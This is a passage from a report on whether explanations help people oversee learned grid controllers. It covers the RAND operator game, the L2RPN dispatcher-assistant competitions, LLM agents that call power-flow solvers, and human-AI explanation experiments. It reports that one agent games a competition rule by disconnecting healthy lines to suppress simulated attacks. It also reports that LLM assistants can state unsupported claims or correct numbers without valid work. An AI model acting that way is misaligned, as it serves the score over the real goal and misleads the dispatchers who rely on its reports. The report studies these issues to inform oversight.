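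This method corrects the interaction by measuring its result, so nobody has to explain either neural network. But it is slow. In tests under fixed conditions, service took two to nine cycles to settle, and each simulated cycle represents a day compressed into an hour. That may be fast enough for a gradual change in demand, but it would not help in a disturbance that leaves operators ten minutes to respond.

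### RAND's model of many operators on one grid

A grid may have dozens of companies making decisions, and not all of them will adopt AI at once. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, examines how the spread of AI might affect such a grid.

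The model is a game between generators, which decide how much power to produce, and aggregators, which decide how much demand to serve. Each earns its own benefit, or pays its own cost, minus a penalty that depends on the gap between total supply and total demand. At each turn, chance selects one operator to reconsider its choice, unless a communication fault has cut it off. The operator picks action *a* with a probability proportional to

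exp(*T* × *u*(*a*))

where *u* is its payoff and *T* sets how strongly it favours the best option. It usually chooses well but occasionally makes a poor choice. Total welfare combines the benefits, costs and penalty for the whole grid.

Tapia and colleagues gave some operators one AI capability at a time. In three versions, these operators acted more often, lost communication half as often, or chose the best option more reliably, and welfare did not fall as more operators adopted the capability. In the fourth, operators with AI could choose from every possible action, while the others considered only actions close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues ran each combination 50 times, for 1,000 turns per run.

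With one or three adopters of each type, welfare rose close to its maximum and stayed there. As the number increased to six, ten and twelve of each, more runs fell towards a much worse equilibrium. Because operators with AI had every action available, a rare bad choice could cause a large swing in supply or demand. The next operator to act might be unable to offset it, or might make another bad choice. Operators with fewer options made smaller mistakes, which others could correct.

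Tapia and colleagues also tested what happens when operators with AI have to stay close to their current action too.

| Situation | Final welfare, in the model's units |
|---|---|
| One or three adopters of each type | About −15,000 to −16,000 |
| Poor equilibrium that runs with more adopters tended towards | About −4,500,000 |
| All operators limited to nearby actions | About −970,000 |

The limit prevented the worst outcome but left welfare far below the level the grid reached with a few unrestricted operators. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a wider but still limited range might do better. They recommend human oversight, or keeping AI in positions where a mistake would matter less.

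The results depend on one model that has not been formally peer reviewed. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the earlier study they built on, and their model does not include overloaded lines or cascades. It also contains no neural networks. Its "AI" operators follow the rule that the earlier study gave all operators, and its "human" operators follow the same rule with fewer options. The finding is therefore about the range of actions available to an operator, and would apply equally to conventional software with the same range.

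A later RAND article claims that operators without AI "struggled to make sense of their often-unexpected moves". This is an interpretation, since the model measures welfare and no operator in it tries to understand another. In the working paper, the operators without AI helped keep the grid stable.

### What a system-level explanation would need

To explain why the two voltages kept growing, an investigator would need a single timeline of both controllers' actions and both voltages. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) builds a similar timeline from logs of actions and performance. Each entry gives the time, the application that acted, the application it affected, the parameter that changed and the performance measure that got worse. In the voltage example, such a timeline might show the two controllers repeatedly disturbing each other.

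The voltage errors grow if the controllers act together and die away if they take turns, so investigators could not explain the failure unless the clocks agreed closely enough to show which happened. Investigators of the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal had this problem with events that happened within a very short time. Some xApps act every 10 milliseconds, so their clocks would have to agree to within a few milliseconds at most.

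A timeline shows the order of events but not what would have happened otherwise. To find that out, investigators can replay the disturbance in a simulator with one controller frozen, meaning its equipment stays at its last setting. If both voltages start 1 percent too high, the replays give these results after ten steps.

| Controllers running | First voltage error | Second voltage error |
|---|---|---|
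| Neither | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| First only | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Second only | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Both, at the same moment | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Freezing either controller prevents the growth, and each controller acting alone improves both voltages, so blaming only one of them would be no more accurate than blaming only the other. FERC and NERC ran the same kind of test when they simulated the 2011 blackout with different actions at El Centro.

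The number of possible replays doubles with each added controller. Ten controllers make 1,024 combinations of frozen and running, which would take about 17 minutes to replay at one second each. The simulator must also include the coupling between the controllers, but perhaps nobody knew that coupling existed. Some radio researchers already test proposed actions on an emulated network before allowing them on the live one, according to *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026). Operators could use a similar emulator to replay events afterwards.

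Attribution, or dividing responsibility among the controllers, is harder still. As in the earlier example of the instability score, Shapley values would split the increase equally between the two controllers and hide the interaction. Using the larger of the two errors in each row of the table, the interaction is

4.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 1.0 = 5.0.

That is more than the entire final error, because the interaction also cancelled the improvement that each controller would have made alone.

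Some tools instead identify a single cause. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes GRAPHICA, a neural network that predicts the type of conflict and the application that caused it. This could save time when one application is responsible, but in the voltage example it would have to pick one of two equally good answers.

Sharma and colleagues attribute changes in a network's performance to its settings. They train a model to predict performance from the settings, use SHAP to find settings that influence the same result, and draw a graph of likely causes. They then estimate how much changing one setting would change the result, both on average and in a particular network state. The graph helps them avoid crediting one setting with the effect of another.

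The simulation included one base station and one user, with settings chosen at random. Random settings make causes easier to separate, but they leave out how applications react to each other. Applied to the two substations, the method could correctly show that lowering the first voltage also lowers the second. An engineer would still need to know how strongly each controller reacts to predict the growing errors.

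### Whether explaining each controller helps

An accurate explanation of each controller can rule out a component fault. If both voltage controllers responded correctly to correct readings, the operator has reason to suspect an interaction between them. But a hurried operator could take the same explanations to mean that nothing is wrong.

A controller's message such as "raised the voltage because it was low" would be more useful if it included the gain, which is the ratio of the correction to the error. If operators knew that both controllers had a gain of 1.2 and that the coupling between them was 0.8, they could calculate 1.2 × (1 + 0.8) = 2.16. Any result above 2 means that a shared error will grow. Gradient methods can estimate a neural network's gain in its current state, but someone would still have to supply the coupling, which is a property of the grid.

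During the disturbance, a chart of both voltages would probably help more. An operator who knew nothing about either controller could see the voltages swing up and down together, a little further each time. If the operator froze one controller after five steps, the other would bring its own voltage back to target and leave the neighbour's about 0.4 percent too low. The operator could do this without a full diagnosis, but would need to see both voltages and have permission to freeze a controller that may belong to another company.

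## AI assistants for grid dispatchers and their warnings

Dispatchers on high-voltage grids will probably first use learned controllers as advisers. In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) expect that no grid operator will hand control to a fully autonomous agent any time soon, because grids must be highly reliable. They propose an assistant that recommends actions and sends an alarm when it is likely to fail. The dispatcher would have to judge whether each recommendation is sound and when to stop relying on the assistant.

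Much of the evidence on AI assistants for grid dispatchers comes from Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE began in 2019.

### How the competitions work

Contestants submit a program, called an agent, which runs a simulated grid in RTE's simulator, Grid2Op. Each step usually represents five minutes.

1. The agent receives the state of the grid.
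2. It does nothing or chooses an action, such as switching a line, rearranging the connections inside a substation or changing a generator's output. The 2021 competition allowed more than 70,000 switching actions.
3. Grid2Op checks that the action obeys the rules, which limit how often an agent can act on the same equipment, and solves the power-flow equations.
4. A line that has been overloaded for too long, about 15 minutes in 2021, disconnects. Its power moves to other lines and may overload them too.

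The agent can simulate an action before choosing it, as a dispatcher might, but it can't predict the outages that another program, the opponent, causes. In 2021 the opponent disconnected one of ten lines about once a day, for two to eight hours, and was more likely to disconnect heavily loaded lines.

A Grid2Op episode typically lasts a simulated week but ends early, in "game over", if any substation loses its supply. The rules also count a disconnected generator as a blackout, though on a real grid either event might be only a local fault.

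In the first competition, an episode scored zero if it ended early, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). Otherwise, the agent earned points for spare capacity on the lines. Later competitions scored the cost of running the grid, including energy losses, payments to generators and blackouts, and some of them also gave points for using renewable power.

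### What the best agents do

The 2019 winner was a neural network that first imitated examples and then learned the value of each action on a grid with 20 lines. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) notes that Grid2Op later allowed a team with no knowledge of power grids to produce a satisfactory agent.

Later agents usually combined learning with simulation and written rules. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), by Artelys, describes the company's 2023 entry, which Artelys says finished first. A rule determines whether the grid needs intervention. A neural network then proposes ways to rearrange substations, and if these are not enough, an optimiser changes the generators' output. The agent simulates each action before taking it, and restores the original layout when the grid is not under strain.

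Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, rely more on simulation. They adapted AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games. When a line approaches its limit, their agent simulates up to 250 continuations and explores the promising ones further. On a 14-bus grid, their best version survived 98.4 percent of the steps on average, compared with 91.8 percent for the best agent without this search and 10.5 percent for doing nothing. These averages use the peak of each training run, so they somewhat overstate typical performance.

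An agent can also do well without learning a decision rule. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes such a controller, which the team entered in the 2026 AI4REALNET competition. It takes candidate actions from an optimiser, simple calculations and a library of 907 substation arrangements, then simulates their effects ten minutes ahead. On a 118-bus grid, it completed 189 of the 208 final test weeks, and 99 percent of its decisions took less than 0.77 seconds. The team also tried learned components but detected no benefit from them.

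This weakens the case for accepting an unreadable policy to get good performance. The controller has too many rules for a dispatcher to follow them all, but it could display the simulated line loadings that led it to choose one action over another.

Some of its success depends on a quirk of the competition. The opponent cancels an attack if any line it could attack in that region is already out of service, so the controller keeps one line disconnected in each of the three regions. In 764 test weeks, this reduced attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completed weeks from 679 to 706. A dispatcher who asked why three healthy lines were disconnected could get an accurate explanation that would make no sense on a real grid, where a storm can bring down a line even if another is already disconnected.

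### A budget for the dispatcher's attention

For the 2021 competition, Marot and colleagues let the agent send an alarm that named one of three areas of the grid. They represented the dispatcher's attention as a budget of at most three units. Each alarm uses one unit, and the budget recovers by 1.5 units a day, so over time an agent can send about one alarm every 16 hours.

An alarm is valid only if it comes between 10 and 60 minutes before a failure. A later one leaves the dispatcher too little time to study the problem, and an earlier one is too unspecific. An episode without a failure earns 100 alarm points, and a failure without a valid alarm costs 200. If a valid alarm comes *m* minutes before the failure, the agent earns

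100 × (1 − |35 − *m*| / 25) × *F*

where *F* is 1 if the alarm names the right area and 0.67 if it does not. Alarm points make up 30 percent of the final score, and the cost of running the grid makes up the rest.

The two best agents came from teams called Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina.

| | Xd_silly | SupremaciaChina |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed, out of 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
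| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

In six of the seven failures without a valid alarm, the best-timed alarm came ten minutes before the end, just too late to count. This often happened after the opponent disconnected an important high-voltage line. In the seventh, SupremaciaChina's agent sent its alarm 75 minutes before the end and then ran out of budget.

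The agents did even worse at naming the area. The published scores don't fit the printed formula, but they do fit if |35 − *m*| / 25 is squared. For example, the printed formula gives an alarm 20 minutes ahead 40 points for the right area or 27 for the wrong one, but the published score is 42.7. Squaring the term gives 64 or 42.7. If the scores were calculated this way, eight of the nine valid alarms named the wrong area. Random guesses would have been right about three times in nine, but nine alarms are too few to show that the agents did worse than chance.

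The scoring rule takes away only a third of the points for this mistake. The mistake could matter more in a control room, because a dispatcher might spend most of the 35 minutes looking at the wrong part of the grid. In that case, an alarm with no location might be safer.

Even with the budget, most alarms did not precede a failure. Xd_silly's agent ran the grid for about 132 simulated days, so it sent roughly 80 alarms. If each of the five failures it warned about had one valid alarm, about one alarm in 16 was valid. Some of the others may have been justified because the agent narrowly avoided a failure, but a dispatcher could not have told which ones.

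### Why better agents can be harder to predict

Marot and colleagues also added simple alarm rules to two agents of their own. One never acted, and the other used simulations to choose remedies. Neither completed any of the 24 scenarios in this test, so there were 24 failures to predict for each.

The first rule sent an alarm if one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave valid warnings in 14 scenarios for the passive agent and 10 for the active one. A second rule, which also simulated the loss of each line the opponent could attack, raised the totals to 21 and 13.

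A passive agent's failures are easier to predict because nothing it does will relieve an overloaded line. With an active agent, the alarm rule also has to predict whether the agent's remedy will work. The rule may send an alarm about a problem that the agent then solves, and have no budget left for another when a remedy fails.

The 2023 competition used alerts about particular lines instead of alarms about areas. The agent has to flag a line in advance if it predicts that losing that line would cause a blackout it can't prevent. RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives the default points after the opponent attacks a line.

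| | Blackout within an hour | No blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Alert beforehand | +2 | −1 |
| No alert | −10 | +1 |

If *p* is the probability of a blackout after the attack, an alert earns 3*p* − 1 points on average and silence earns 1 − 11*p*. An alert therefore earns more than silence on average if *p* is more than 1/7, or about 14 percent. At that threshold, six of every seven scored alerts would be needless. Alerts about lines that the opponent doesn't attack don't affect the reward, and there is no attention budget, so an agent could flood a dispatcher with alerts without losing points.

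### Performance, warnings and checkable proposals

A good operating score is a poor guide to the quality of an agent's warnings, as the 2023 results illustrate. Artelys' table gives these scores for the top three entries.

| Entry | Operating score | Warning score |
|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 61.52 | 61.13 |
| Second place | 61.93 | 48.97 |
| Third place | 59.44 | 46.55 |

The second entry ran the grid slightly better than the first but was much worse at predicting when it would fail. The passive agent in the 2021 experiment is a more extreme case, since it never helped the grid but its failures were the easiest to predict.

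Even if an agent is capable and its warnings are reliable, a dispatcher may be unable to check its proposals. A single switching action is fairly easy to check, because the dispatcher can simulate it and compare the line loadings before and after. But Xd_silly's agent planned up to four actions ahead, and the first action in such a plan may look pointless without the others. In one episode, SupremaciaChina's agent made a long series of changes that took the grid far from its normal layout, and Marot and colleagues thought the agent seemed to lack direction. A dispatcher could approve each step in such a series and still lose track of where the grid was heading.

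For a dispatcher to check a plan, the assistant would have to display the whole sequence, the loadings after each action, and the effect of a line failing halfway through. The dispatcher would also need time to read this information. If approving each of four actions took five minutes, the last approval would come after 20 minutes, by which time an overloaded line would have disconnected under the 2021 rules. In the competitions, the agents act without waiting for approval, so their scores don't include this delay.

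### From the competitions to the control room

RTE has long said that it aims to build an assistant. Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, argued that operators faced more and more information and applications and needed a more unified way to work with them. In a presentation, Marot (2022) described the agents as still far from nearly perfect and proposed an assistant that would leave operators in control. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) suggests that operators could learn from such agents about flexibility in the grid that people had not discovered.

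Artelys is working with the grid operator TenneT on software that suggests substation layouts for the following day. Planning a day ahead gives people hours to compare and test a proposal, so a slow check matters much less than during an overload. For real-time use, Artelys considers interface design probably the most important unsolved problem, and says its results also need testing on real grids.

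In the United States, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services plan to test AI tools for grid operators in a more realistic setting, the laboratory's operations centre, according to an announcement on AZoM. The tools are meant to sort incoming data and help people make decisions, such as where to shut off power during a wildfire. However, according to a project description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, planners and operators hesitate to adopt AI methods they can't fully understand or trust.

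No dispatcher took part in the scored runs of the 2021 competition, so nobody took over after an alarm. Each alarm reduced the attention budget by the same amount, however busy a dispatcher would have been. The scoring was based on the assumption that a person warned 35 minutes ahead could have saved the grid, which the competition did not test. Marot and colleagues themselves warn that people who supervise a reliable system can lose track of what it is doing and find it hard to step in.

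The simulated grids also fail much more often than real ones. The grid failed under Xd_silly's agent in a third of its test weeks. If failures were rarer, a larger share of the agent's alarms would be false, as with detectors of unfamiliar states. The agent would probably send fewer alarms on a grid with fewer outages, but its developers would have to measure how many fewer.

The agents also receive the complete state of the grid, whereas control-room operators in Spain in April 2025 could not see the output of many small solar plants. Most L2RPN agents are the only controller on their grid apart from its automatic protection. *MARL2GRID-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) now provides a benchmark for several learned controllers on one grid, but a real assistant would also have to work alongside remedial action schemes and neighbouring companies' software.

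### Language models that call power-flow solvers

Some newer assistants use a language model to turn plain-English requests into engineering calculations. The model chooses a study and sends the inputs to a conventional solver, which calculates the flows. The model then writes an answer from the results.

Huang, Kapoor and Louise (2026) describe such a system from their company, Grid Agents, in *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment*. It helps engineers decide whether and how a new power plant or large customer can connect to the grid, which is a planning task rather than live dispatch. Solvers calculate every number it reports, and engineers make the decisions.

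Huang and colleagues point out that a correct number doesn't prove that the model did the right work. The model may have remembered the number, guessed it or studied the wrong state of the grid. They therefore replay its requests to the solver and check that it ran the required study on the required state. A system's score in their tests is

0.25 × numerical closeness + 0.25 × accuracy + 0.5 × share of tasks with a correct answer and correct work.

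A system that gave every answer correctly but had no valid work behind any of them would score only 0.5 out of 1.

The tests contain 519 tasks on grids of 4 to 9,241 buses. Seven of the tasks, which involve switching after two lines fail, come from RL2Grid, a benchmark developed by MIT, RTE and the British operator National Grid ESO. The company's system scored highest overall. Its developers also assembled and graded the tests, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

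Their questions about British grid regulations showed a similar mismatch between answers and evidence. Both their system and a general coding assistant answered all 45 correctly, but the coding assistant found only 86 percent of the right evidence, compared with 97 percent for their system. On questions that asked for a number from a single passage, the coding assistant found only 62.5 percent. A reviewer would have had to search for the correct passage to confirm those answers.

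The same problem could arise in a control room. Suppose a dispatcher asks at 11:00 whether a line can go out of service for maintenance at 14:00. The assistant runs a calculation that leaves out the line and replies with three claims.

| Claim in the answer | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The highest loading will be 92 percent, on line 7 | Rerun the solver with the same inputs |
| The outage will therefore be safe at 14:00 | Look up which hour's demand the solver used |
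| Line 7 is heavily loaded because there is little wind in the north | Rerun the solver with more wind |

If the assistant used the demand at 11:00, rerunning the solver would confirm the 92 percent. But if demand is 10 percent higher at 14:00 and the flow on line 7 rises in proportion, its loading will be about 101 percent. The solver worked correctly, but the model gave it the wrong hour's demand. The claim about wind may have no calculation behind it, even though it reads as smoothly as the others.

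*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes stories that rationalise a result from explanations people can test. An assistant could help dispatchers tell them apart by showing the solver's inputs and outputs separately from the assistant's own text, with the time of the grid state at the top. In the maintenance example, the dispatcher would see "11:00" above the 92 percent figure and could ask for the 14:00 forecast before approving the outage.

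## Experiments on whether explanations help people find errors

A dispatcher who sees "11:00" above a loading figure could notice that the assistant used the wrong hour's demand. Only an experiment can show whether dispatchers would notice. Researchers have run many experiments on explanations, but most do not measure whether people find errors, and few test people who work in control rooms.

### What counts as finding an error

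To restore operators' ability to diagnose failures, explanations must help them identify a wrong decision, or its cause, in the time available. Recognising a wrong decision is usually easier than finding its cause. A dispatcher can see that a switching action would overload a line, and reject it, without knowing whether a faulty sensor, an unfamiliar grid state or another controller led to it. Researchers also have to count how often people reject correct decisions, because someone who rejected every decision would catch every error.

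Trust, satisfaction and agreement with the AI are easier to measure, but all three can rise while people miss more errors. Average accuracy can also rise while people miss more errors, as in this hypothetical case.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI is right | 95% | 98% |
| Accuracy when the AI is wrong | 50% | 35% |
| Average, if the AI is wrong 16% of the time | 87.8% | 87.9% |
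| Average, if the AI is wrong 1% of the time | 94.6% | 97.4% |

With explanations, people miss 65 of every 100 errors instead of 50. Explanations hardly change average accuracy if the AI is often wrong, and they raise it by almost three points if the AI is rarely wrong. Average accuracy is a poorer measure of whether operators catch a controller's mistakes when the controller is more reliable.

### A readable formula and an overpriced apartment

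In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested whether people use a model better when they can read it. In four experiments, 3,800 laypeople recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some saw the formula, and others saw only the prices it gave. Both groups saw the same prices, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

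The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who noticed the odd layout could correct for the error.

| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller corrections |
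| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw a warning about the odd layout | Smaller corrections without the warning, no significant difference with it |

People who saw a formula with only two inputs were better at predicting the price it would give. But in the first two experiments, people who could see the formula gave estimates closer to its inflated price than people who could not. The test statistics for the fourth experiment imply a modest gap of about 0.36 standard deviations among people who got no warning.

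Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment. The effect disappeared when the researchers asked people for an estimate first or warned them about the odd layout, and both changes drew attention back to the apartment. That warning resembles an alarm from a detector of unfamiliar states, but it was a best case because the researchers knew which apartments were odd and never sent a false alarm.

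Advice could also mislead people when it came with no explanation. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model gave better estimates than people with one. Among those with a model, people who could read its formula did worst.

The readable formula helped the researchers choose the odd apartments, because they could see how much weight it gave to bathrooms. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. The formula helped people who had time to study it and look for its flaws, but hindered people judging one case after another. Engineers and dispatchers may differ in the same way.

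### Explanations that persuade

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law-school admission test. After screening, about 100 people remained in each group. The AI was correct on 84 percent of the reviews and 65 percent of the logic questions, close to what people achieved alone. This mattered because people would have had little to correct if the AI had been much better than they were.

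One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, given as highlighted words in the review or as a short written argument for an answer. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for those who saw the AI's answer and confidence and 88 percent for those who also saw an explanation of that answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone in any of the tasks.

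The averages combined two opposite effects. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong, because they led people to accept its mistakes. On book reviews, people with explanations did about 5 percent better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and so learned to rely on the AI less.

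One of the researchers tried to improve the explanations for some groups by selecting the most convincing phrases by hand, but these groups' accuracy on the reviews did not significantly improve. Even so, on beer reviews, 70 percent of those who saw hand-picked explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence. A survey of users would therefore have favoured the explanations, even though they made no measurable difference to accuracy.

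In some groups, the AI also highlighted evidence for the answer it had rejected. This seemed to reduce blind agreement, particularly when the AI's confidence was low, but did not significantly raise overall accuracy. A grid assistant could similarly show the strongest reason against its proposal, though dispatchers would still have to work out what to do instead.

### Averages across hundreds of experiments

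*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, measured in standard deviations), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

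Newer evidence partly changes this. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for and read studies, including 420 papers on generative AI. Its two main results, 0.53 and −0.35, were similar to the earlier ones, but people gained more from AI when it gave explanations.

That does not mean they found more errors, because the studies measured speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. If the AI is better than its users and explanations persuade them to accept more of its advice, their performance will improve even if they never catch a mistake. The researchers also call the finding exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. They manually checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

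The earlier analysis has a more useful result for control rooms. People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from a single study.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
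| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

These results suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. An experienced dispatcher may be better than the AI at judging whether a line can safely go out of service, but worse at choosing among thousands of ways to rearrange substations. Learned controllers are most attractive for tasks like the second, where operators may be least able to tell good advice from bad.

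### Licensed crews, air traffic controllers and dispatchers

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed nuclear plant crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's control room. In the first two, crews appeared to perform better when displays showed them what the plant's interlocks, controllers, protections and automatic programs were doing. The benefit did not recur in the third, where automation carried out the steps of operating procedures and a separate display represented it to the crew.

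A learned controller that reroutes power is more like the procedure automation than like an interlock, because it chooses a series of actions across the system. The result therefore gives reason not to assume that the benefit would carry over to such a controller. However, it comes from only one experiment, and human performance includes more than finding errors.

The displays that helped made the automation's activity visible, much as a display of the inverters' reactive power would have done in the earlier voltage example. SHAP instead produces a list of influential inputs, and the displays' success isn't evidence that crews would benefit from such a list.

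Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, reviewed tests of the best-known model of how automation should present itself to operators. The US military had developed the model for decision aids. Showing operators more information only sometimes improved task performance, and it had little or no effect on their awareness of the situation. The results are hard to compare because different teams put different information on their screens under the same label. Skraaning and colleagues considered it premature to treat the model as validated.

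The European project MAHALO tested a learned system that proposes ways to keep aircraft apart. Its field trials involved 36 working air traffic controllers in two countries. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* describes the three displays they used. The simplest showed only the proposed heading, another added a diagram of areas the aircraft had to avoid, and the most detailed added a written reason. The amount of detail had no consistent effect by itself, but controllers responded better to proposals that matched the distance they liked to keep between aircraft.

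According to CORDIS, the project's measures included acceptance, agreement, workload and general feedback. Acceptance can only show whether controllers find errors if some proposals are wrong and the researchers know which ones. The preference for familiar advice is a concern because a controller may accept a bad proposal that looks like something they would have done.

There is less evidence about grid dispatchers. Viebahn et al. (2025) evaluated GridOptions, one of the first AI-based tools in a transmission operator's control room, by studying the user experience. Such a study can show whether operators find the tool convenient and clear, but not whether they would notice a bad recommendation.

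In *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, Cho and Lee (2026) designed a display to help operators diagnose faults. It lists several possible faults with the AI's confidence in each, the measurements behind them, and whether the plant meets the conditions for starting the matching procedure. It also shows whether the sensors seem reliable and how long remains before the reactor shuts down. The paper covers only the design, so it provides no evidence that operators diagnose faults faster with the display. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an earlier trial of a nuclear diagnosis aid on 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators.

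### Information that improved performance

Some experiments outside the control room did find benefits. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that people used automation more accurately when it showed more information about itself. Letting them choose how much to see worked no better than a fixed setting. This is a reason to doubt one remedy Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed, hiding a model's details until the user asks for them.

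In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested an imperfect decision aid in a simplified ship-navigation task. Participants who learned beforehand which features of the situation the aid used followed its advice more often and performed better. In a second experiment, showing the aid's confidence next to each recommendation had no benefit.

Since the people in the first experiment followed the aid more often, their improvement may have come from accepting good advice rather than rejecting bad advice. But instruction before a shift uses none of the time budget. It could also cover information that a learned model doesn't use, such as the lines' electrical properties in LUMINA's case.

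### From the laboratory to the control room

The apartment experiments tested laypeople, so they do not prove that explanations would make a utility's dispatchers miss errors. Dispatchers' training might help them notice an unusual grid state before an explanation distracted them. Laboratory findings have failed to carry over to experts before. Many laboratory studies suggested that more automation improves routine work but leaves people worse at handling failures. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find this trade-off among expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator.

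Critics questioned the kind of automation Jamieson and Skraaning had chosen and whether the study was large enough to detect the effect. But after twenty years of simulator studies, they maintain that general models of human performance are little help in predicting how well operators will perform. If they are right, encouraging laboratory results deserve as much caution as discouraging ones.

For the results to carry over to operators' work, errors would also have to be about as frequent there as in the experiments. The AI misjudged about 16 percent of the reviews, and two of the last twelve apartments in the first price experiment were odd. Suppose a grid assistant makes 20 recommendations per shift and one in 1,000 is wrong. A dispatcher would then see a wrong recommendation about once in 50 shifts, and might have stopped checking carefully long before then. In this respect, people probably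 appear more vigilant in the experiments than they would be at work.

Participants' time pressure also differed from a dispatcher's. They took about 17 seconds per review and a minute per logic question, and neither study paid them for speed. During an overload, an explanation might save a dispatcher several minutes of searching or waste some of the ten minutes available, and these experiments can't show which is more likely. The nuclear simulator is more realistic, but its results concern displays of conventional automation.

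Dispatchers can check an explanation by running a power-flow solver, whereas the online participants who read about an overpriced apartment had only their own judgment. An explanation that led a dispatcher to the right calculation could therefore be more useful in a control room than in these experiments.

The main limitation of this evidence is that rejecting advice is different from diagnosing a fault. Participants who doubted a price did not have to find out why it was wrong, and each worked with only one model. None of the experiments measured whether people could diagnose an interaction between learned controllers. The nuclear studies came closest, because a plant's controllers and protections can affect one another, but they used conventional automation. A direct test, if one exists, would be stronger evidence than all of these experiments.

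A simple simulator would be enough for such a test. It could reproduce the two voltage controllers from the earlier example and give crews 11 minutes to find the cause of the problem. Every crew would see a chart of both voltages, and half would also see an explanation of each controller's actions. Researchers would count how many crews in each group identified the interaction in time.

The researchers would need many crews, however. If 50 percent succeeded with the chart alone and 70 percent with explanations as well, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level would require about 93 crews in each group. Experiments with trained operators are usually much smaller. MAHALO had 36 air traffic controllers, and van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 ship navigators in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*.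 Giving each crew several faults would reduce the number needed, but a crew that had already found one pair of controllers working against each other would know to look for another.

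## Reconstructing a learned controller's decisions after an accident

Investigators may have months to make a diagnosis that a control-room crew would have to make in minutes. They need to know what the controller did, which inputs led it to do so, and why training produced a controller that responds to those inputs in that way. A log of commands and times is enough to establish what the controller did. To find out which inputs mattered, investigators also need a record of the inputs, and usually a copy of the controller that they can rerun with some inputs changed. No accident log can explain why training produced this behavior, because that depends on the training data, the reward and many small adjustments made long before the accident.

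Investigations of two crashes involving self-driving cars illustrate how much logs can establish.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

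| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
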